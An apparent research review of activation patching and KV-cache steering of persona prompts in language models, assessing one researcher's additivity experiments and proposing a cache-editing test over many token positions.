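The sum's KL of 0.0004 at layer 6 would score only 0.2 if the baseline activation gave 0.0005, but 0.99 if the baseline gave 0.04. In the first case, the result would provide almost no evidence about addition. Xu reports the raw KL without this kind of normalisation.

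Normalisation is common in this type of experiment, known as activation patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) measures a patch's effect against the corrupted run, which uses the altered prompt without a patch. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, divide the difference in output that remains after patching by the difference before it, much as in the formula above.

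Other experiments suggest that the control could matter a lot in early layers. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of models that process speech, swapped the activation at the answer position in layer 1 as a null control and found almost no effect. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) swapped activations between prompts that differed only in the user's request. In Gemma and Qwen models, the early effects came from the words of the request, and the largest later effects came from attention at the last prompt token.

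Xu's results follow the same pattern. KL is lowest where the last token probably matters least, and it rises with depth. The rise could mean that persona and task interact more in later layers, or only that errors at this position affect the output more. Reporting the normalised score for each layer would separate these explanations, since it would stay high if the sum were accurate and only the effect of errors had changed. Xu also found low KL for additive substitution at earlier positions in the user's message, which would be expected if an error at almost any single position has little effect on the output.

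### Marker words

Xu also tested whether the answers still show the persona. Each persona has a list of marker words, such as "scalability" and "redundancy" for a software engineer or "palate" and "garnish" for the chef. Answers contained markers in 66.7% of cells with the untouched prompt, 58.3% with the sum substituted, and 62.5% with the persona shift removed from the activation.

The persona shift therefore made no visible difference. If the test covered all 48 cells, these percentages correspond to 32, 28 and 30 cells, and gaps of two to four cells are too small to rank the three conditions. The markers must have come mostly from something other than the shift, possibly the persona text, which was still in the prompt.

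Some markers may not have come from the persona. One task asks for a review of a design in which eight services share a single database, and almost any competent answer might mention scalability or a single point of failure. The schoolteacher's list includes "for example" and "understand", which might appear in any explanation. Counting the same words in answers from "a thoughtful person" would show how often they appear without the persona.

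### Local additivity with two cues in a conversation

Yan and colleagues ran a similar four-way comparison with more controls, on five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They studied how models combine hints about a user's race, gender or age when the user never states them. In the two-attribute conversations, the user gives two hints about each attribute, such as a cultural reference or slang, and then asks for five film recommendations. In the single-attribute versions, neutral remarks replace the hints about one attribute, so the remaining attribute still has two hints.

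At the last token of the final request, the researchers measured the shift from a neutral conversation and fitted the combined shift as a weighted sum:

v_AB ≈ α·v_A + β·v_B

For race and gender on Llama-3-8B, the weights averaged 0.84 and 0.80, somewhat below the 1 and 1 of exact addition. Across all models and pairs of attributes, the part of the combined shift that the weighted sum didn't explain averaged 30 to 42% of the shift's length. This corresponds to a cosine similarity of roughly 0.91 to 0.96 between the weighted sum and the real shift, so the combination is approximately linear. Exact addition would fit less well because the researchers chose the best weights for each conversation.

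The shifts were also specific to the conversation. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, a conversation's own single-cue shifts scored 0.65 on average, while those from another conversation about the same attributes scored 0.10. The combined and single-cue versions of a conversation share many of the same words, which may explain part of the fit. A stored average vector for an attribute would miss most of what makes a conversation's single-cue shifts add up to its combined shift.

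The two cues' effects on the models' recommendations were less additive than their effects on the activations. Yan and colleagues measured how far the plots of the recommended films moved from those in the neutral conversation. With both cues, the plots moved 28 to 38% less than the sum of their movements with each cue alone. The list has only five places, so films that reflect one cue leave less room for the other. Ordinary variation between lists could also account for part of the shortfall, because it counts twice in the sum but only once in the combined result.

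The interaction term can also be calculated for behaviour. On Llama, hints that the user was Black rather than White raised the share of films with racial associations by 0.264 when other hints suggested a woman, but by only 0.096 when they suggested a man, giving an interaction of 0.264 − 0.096 = 0.168. Only 12 of the 405 interactions the researchers tested were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and two of the five models had none.

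### Injecting the sum without the persona text

Xu next tests whether the sum can replace the persona text. The host prompt no longer contains the persona, so the model can't read it again. The target is the model's output on the full prompt with the long persona.

| Injected activation | KL to the target | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.05 | 0% |
| Sum of baseline, persona shift and task shift | 2.84 | 7% |
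| True activation from the full prompt | 2.64 | 13% |

The true activation contains any interaction between persona and task, so errors from addition can't explain its failure. Using it instead of the sum lowers the KL by only 0.20 and leaves a gap of 2.64. Most of the problem must come from changing only a single site. Addition may still introduce some error, since the sum produced only about half the small improvement that the true activation did.

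These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the experiments test different things. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of patching. Patching a corrupted activation into a normal run tests whether the original activation was necessary, while patching a normal activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. Xu's substitution into the full prompt is close to the test of necessity, and the injection into the host prompt is a test of sufficiency. An activation can easily fail both tests if the same information is available elsewhere in the prompt.

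The ten-token comparison may also explain why the true activation closed only about 13% of the gap. A correct activation at the last prompt token mainly helps predict the answer's first token. If the gap were spread evenly over the ten tokens, fixing the first one completely would close 10% of it. The injected activation can also affect later tokens, which can attend to its position, but they can attend to the many unchanged positions around it as well. Reporting the KL separately for each token would test this explanation.

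Substituting activations at several layers didn't solve the problem either. It gives the model more accurate activations at one position, but the rest of the host prompt still contains no persona.

Task vectors can succeed under similar conditions because the tasks are usually simple and the answers short. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) also compresses prompts for toy tasks into one injected vector, but suggests that injecting several vectors at once could supply richer information. A long persona is a much harder case because it has to influence word choice, tone and content throughout an answer.

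Xu's failure also doesn't contradict the results with persona vectors. Those vectors are averages over whole responses and are usually applied at every generated token, whereas Xu's injection happens only once.

### How later tokens keep reading the persona

When a model processes a token, each attention layer computes a key and a value from that token's activation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the key as an index of what information is present, and the value as the information itself. The model stores both in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text for each new token.

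A new token computes a query, which the model compares with all the stored keys. As Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, write it, the output of attention is

softmax(q·Kᵀ / √d)·V

where q is the query, K and V contain the stored keys and values, and d is the length of each key. The softmax function turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. A token whose key matches the query well gets a high weight, so its value contributes more to the output.

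The persona text therefore stays available for the whole answer. Xu's description of the software engineer has 22 words. If that is 25 tokens, Gemma's 26 layers store keys and values from 25 × 26 = 650 activations for the description. The model can attend to different parts of it as it generates each token, such as the engineer's concern with reliability in one sentence and with architecture in the next. A single injected activation would have to contain everything the answer will need.

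The whole cache can replace the text exactly. In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) stored the keys and values computed from passages of text and later loaded them in place of the text. The answers to 700 questions were identical to those with the text in the prompt, on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In theory, they have to be identical if the formatting is the same, because earlier tokens can't depend on later ones. A stored persona would work the same way before any task, but it would be a large collection of keys and values rather than a single vector.

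Information about a persona also spreads to other words. In "As X, do Y", the task follows the persona, so the task's tokens can attend to the persona and store some of that information in their own keys and values. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) found this kind of spread for named entities. When the researchers stopped the surrounding words from attending to an entity's name, the model often failed to copy the name correctly, although the final position could still attend to it. Restoring that attention in only one or two layers could repair the copying. If personas work similarly, restoring every word of the description might not be enough when the task's tokens were processed without it.

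### Steering through the cache

Beckmann and Butlin changed the persona of Qwen 3 32B by editing its cache. They gave the model a conversation in which it had gradually come to describe itself as conscious. They then moved the cache entries for all of its earlier response tokens, in layers 32 to 47, about 15% towards its usual assistant persona, leaving the visible text unchanged.

When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited model always called itself a language model. Over 12 other questions, a judge's score for the conscious persona fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a 0-to-9 scale. The experiment is preliminary, and moving a model back to its default may be easier than giving it a new persona, but it does show that a model's answers depend on stored information about its persona as well as on the visible words.

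Stored text can also steer personality when it is available in only some layers. In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned descriptions of Big Five traits into keys and values and added them only to selected layers. The table compares this method with an ordinary prompt and with a vector added to the residual stream. The score is the change in the target trait minus the average change in the other traits, based on the models' answers to a questionnaire.

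| Model | Prompt | Added vector | Stored keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.645 | 0.185 | 0.775 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.355 | 0.115 | 0.270 |

The stored text did much better than the vector on both models and better than the prompt on Llama. This fits the idea that a persona works best when the model can use several pieces of it. But the stored text also has separate strength settings, and its effect adapts to each query, unlike a fixed vector's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the number of pieces.

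Combining several stored texts also isn't simple addition, because the texts and the prompt all compete for attention. A second persona can therefore reduce the influence of the first, even if their keys and values are perpendicular.

Pustovit instead added two vectors to the stored values, one from code with careful error handling and the other from well-documented code. On Qwen3-8B, the score for error handling was 0.40 without steering, 1.27 with its own vector, 0.73 with the documentation vector and 1.67 with both. Adding the two separate gains to the baseline gives 1.60, close to the measured 1.67. For documentation, the same calculation would give 4.80, but the two vectors together scored 3.40, less than the 3.80 from the documentation vector alone.

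Pustovit concludes that the vectors combine without interference because they are nearly perpendicular. The documentation scores don't fully support this. The measurements are also noisy. An earlier test in the same paper gave an error-handling score of 1.93 for what appears to be the same vector at the same strength, but the score in this one was 1.27. That difference is larger than the gain from combining the vectors.

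### A test over many positions

*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) shows how much the number of token positions can matter. The researchers put learned vectors before a logic problem to change the model's answer, then tried to undo the change by copying in activations from a run without those vectors. In 24 cases on a Gemma model, copying the activations for all the prompt's tokens at one layer removed 79% of the effect. Copying only those for the token just before the answer removed about 1%.

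A similar experiment could show where the model stores the persona from a role prompt. The host prompt would keep the task but use a neutral persona with the same number of tokens as the real one, so that every position has a counterpart. The model would process every token of this prompt except the last. The researchers would then edit the cache at every layer before the model processes the last token and generates the answer.

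| Cache entries to change | New entries | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Persona words | From the full prompt | Measure what the description provides by itself |
| Task words | From the full prompt | Measure how much of the persona the task words have absorbed |
| Both | From the full prompt | Check the method, since the KL should be zero |
| Task words | Host entries plus the persona's average shift | Test addition at many positions |
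| Task words | Host entries plus another persona's average shift | Control for the effect of any similar change |

The researchers would calculate the average shift from the baseline task by averaging the cache entries over the task's words, once with the chosen persona and once with the neutral one, and subtracting. Because this calculation never uses the full prompt, it would be a fair test of whether a persona shift from one task can be added to another.

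Keys need special treatment because these models rotate them according to their position in the text. When Pustovit added vectors to the stored keys as well as the values, only 27% of outputs remained coherent at a coefficient of 1. The researchers could calculate the shift before the rotation or change only the values.

If the average shift lowered the KL nearly as much as the task words' true entries did, a persona could be added as one vector, as long as it was applied at many positions. If the true entries worked much better, the persona's effect would depend on the particular words of the task. The control with another persona is essential because changing many positions can move the output for reasons unrelated to their content. In *Represented but Ignored*, replacing the activations at every position sometimes shifted the answer opposite to the intended direction.
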